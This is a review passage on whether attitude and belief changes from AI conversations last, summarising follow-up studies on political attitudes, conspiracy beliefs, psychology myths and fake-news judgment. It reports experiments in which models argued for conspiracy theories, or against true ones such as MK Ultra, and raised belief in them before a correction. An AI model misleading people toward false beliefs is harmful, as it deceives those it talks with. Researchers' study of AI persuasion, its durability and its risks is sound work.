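The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they surveyed 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments, about 69% of the original participants. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish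 from zero. AI's lead over people was still detectable but had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. But people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for differences in who came back.

| Follow-up | Subject | Persuader | Interval | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
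| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* | Conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 months | 58% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions | Textbook passage | 2 months | 47% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political attitudes | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political attitudes | Several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
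| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political attitudes | People | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not detectable |

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the tutor's advantage over the textbook passage had diminished after two months. They estimate that the tutor lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the passage right after the session, 12.2 points more at ten days and 8.1 points more at two months. The last difference is not statistically significant, but it is less than 2 points smaller than the first. Its margin of error runs from about 1 point in the textbook's favour to 17 points in the tutor's. With little more than a hundred people left in each group, the study is too small to show whether the advantage lasted.

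Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants in their donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and again asked how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence the first time to 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0. However, the charity kept the money from the first decision, so persuasion that leads to an immediate and irreversible choice can have results that outlast the change of mind.

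### Why retention varies

Effects have more time to fade over a longer interval, but interval length can't fully explain the differences in how much they fade. Effects on political attitudes faded more in one month than effects on beliefs about conspiracy theories or psychology did in two.

A constant rate of fading does not fit both political studies. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A constant rate that left 14% after ten months would have left 82% after the first month, rather than 40%. Both results would fit if most of the fading happened in the first few weeks and the rest of the effect faded slowly. This is only a rough guess, because the two studies used different models and sets of issues.

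How long an effect lasts may depend more on the subject. A good argument against a factual claim can remove someone's main reason for believing it, and she would need to forget the argument or find a new reason to believe the claim again. An attitude to a policy usually rests on many considerations. A conversation may draw her attention to a few of them without changing the others, which regain their influence once she forgets the conversation.

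Psychologists have also found that people often keep relying on a false claim after someone corrects it, especially if they have nothing to replace it with. In the conspiracy experiment, the model mainly offered ordinary explanations for the events, which may have helped the new beliefs last. In a survey that Corbett and Tangen adapted from that experiment, the tutor also used factual explanations, but over 40% of its effect had gone by two months, so factual subject matter alone does not guarantee high retention.

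The studies also recruited different kinds of people. The conspiracy and misconception experiments included only believers, and the models responded to each person's own reasons for believing. The political experiments included supporters and opponents of the position, as well as people with no strong view. Someone who has hardly thought about an issue may be easily persuaded, then persuaded back just as easily. Reporting retention separately for people with weak and strong starting views would help test this.

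What people hear afterwards probably also affects how long a change in belief lasts. Someone who discusses a British policy with a model in the autumn may well have heard the opposing case several times by the following September. Few people come across new arguments that the moon landings were faked unless they look for them. Myths about the brain fall somewhere in between, since people keep repeating them, and repetition alone can make a claim seem more true. A person who returns to her old view because she heard a good reply has changed her mind again, but in the survey this looks the same as forgetting.

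Some of the lost effect may never have been a change of belief. A participant who adjusts her rating to please the researcher has little reason to do so ten months later, when she may not remember which side the persuader took. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could be real changes that faded, or could partly be ratings that did not reflect what people thought.

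According to an influential theory in psychology, attitudes formed through careful thought last longer than those formed from superficial cues, such as a speaker's manner. Costello, Pennycook and Rand take the durability of their effect as a sign that participants seriously considered the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, in which case the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. They saw no sign of this, but retention could plausibly have been as high as 26% for both AI and human persuaders, so the study can't show that either kind of persuasion lasts longer.

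Corbett and Tangen offer a similar explanation for the tutor. They suggest that a conversation makes a correction easy to take in, and that claims that are easy to take in feel true for a while even if people haven't thought them through. But the tutor's effect faded only slightly more than the textbook's. Between the end of the session and the two-month survey, average belief rose by 4.8 points in the tutor group and 4.3 points in the textbook group.

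### Whether truth outlasts falsehood

None of these follow-ups compares true claims with false ones. Two concern attitudes, and the other two tested arguments for the accepted view, made by a model or in a textbook passage. To learn whether the effects of true claims last longer, researchers would also need to persuade people of something false and leave them misinformed until the later survey. But research ethics rules usually require researchers to correct the falsehood at the end of the session.

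In the conspiracy experiments of 2024, the model tried to persuade a few participants of a falsehood. About 1.2% of participants named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and the model argued against these theories too. Belief in them rose by an estimated 6.5 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so there were far too few of these people to study how their beliefs changed over time.

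In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory. After these participants had given their second rating, a message explained that the model might have misled them, and they had to show that they had understood it. They then talked to another model, which went through the false claims from the first conversation and rebutted them. In the first study, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before the experiment. In the second, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 below the starting level. (These estimates come from separate comparisons, so they don't add up exactly with the earlier increases.)

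People can evidently be talked out of a belief that a model has just talked them into. Without the correction, the belief might have faded within a week or lasted for years. The ratings after the correction are also especially vulnerable to demand effects, because participants had just heard that the researchers considered some of the model's claims false.

Costello and colleagues say that the correction more than undid the original effect, because participants who heard the case for their theory and then the correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Their belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in the first study and 3.2 points below it in the second. Belief fell further, by 12.1 and 12.9 points, among participants who heard only arguments against their theory. The false arguments may have left some influence behind, or the correcting model may have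 been less persuasive because it was instructed to rebut particular claims instead of the theory as a whole. Giving the same correction to people who had never heard the case for the theory would help separate these explanations.

Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting changes, because very large shifts were more common when the model argued against a theory, but they say this needs further research. One reason this is plausible, even if true and false beliefs fade at the same rate, is that a larger shift is more likely to keep someone past the midpoint between two answers after most of it fades. Suppose two people start 5 points on the wrong side of the midpoint, and one moves 15 points toward the other side while the other moves 40. If both retain 14% of the shift, the first returns to her old answer and the second just keeps her new one.

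Researchers could test this with claims that do little harm. A person who believes a wrong answer to the canoe puzzle for a week is unlikely to suffer for it. Participants could agree in advance to receive the correct answers only after the follow-up, and researchers would have to ask them not to look the answers up.

Debate judges could be tested the same way. The accuracy figures from the debate experiments in earlier sections come from answers judges gave at the end of a session. Researchers would need to withhold the correct answer until after the later test, which would otherwise mostly measure whether judges remember being told it. They could then find out whether judges' answers last longer after a debate than after a consultancy. Answers might last longer after a debate because the judges have already heard the opposing case and are less likely to be surprised by it later.

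Whether the effect lasts matters less for the original purpose of debate, though, because the winning agent keeps its reward even if the judge changes her mind the next day.

### Lasting beliefs and lasting skills

A person can keep a corrected belief for months without getting better at judging new claims. Researchers can test for a wider benefit by asking about claims that the conversation did not cover. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, average belief in 15 common theories fell by 3.05 points in the treated group, and two months later it was still 2.46 points below its starting level. Corbett and Tangen found no similar effect on other misconceptions. They had pointed out beforehand that conspiracy theories often support one another, while myths about psychology tend to be isolated mistakes.

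Even the effect's spread to other conspiracy theories may reflect greater suspicion of all such theories, including true ones, rather than a new skill.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people got better at telling real news from fake. Each news item was a headline with a picture, either real or generated by AI. Participants completed sessions at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

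Talking to the model raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Participants changed their answer in 81% of the conversations where they had started out wrong, but in only about 1% of those where they had started out right. The researchers had removed the items that the model got wrong in testing, so anyone who simply adopted its answers could do very well. The gain may mostly reflect trust in a reliable model rather than good judgment.

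Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was in recognising fake items. Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before people had any help, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, but this could be chance (the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the model or grew tired during each session, then partly recovered before the next one.

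These results are fairly good evidence that the conversations taught people little about spotting fake news, but much weaker evidence that using the model made people worse at it. The researchers describe no comparison group that judged the same items without AI, so the decline could come from boredom or from harder items in later sessions. The final test was also longer in weeks 2 and 4 than in week 0, because it included two items from the previous session. The analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

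The way the model helps may affect how much people learn. Participants tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own when the model asked them guiding questions, and worse when it gave the answer at the start. But Rani and colleagues looked at 21 conversational strategies in an exploratory analysis, so some correlations would appear by chance. The model may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.
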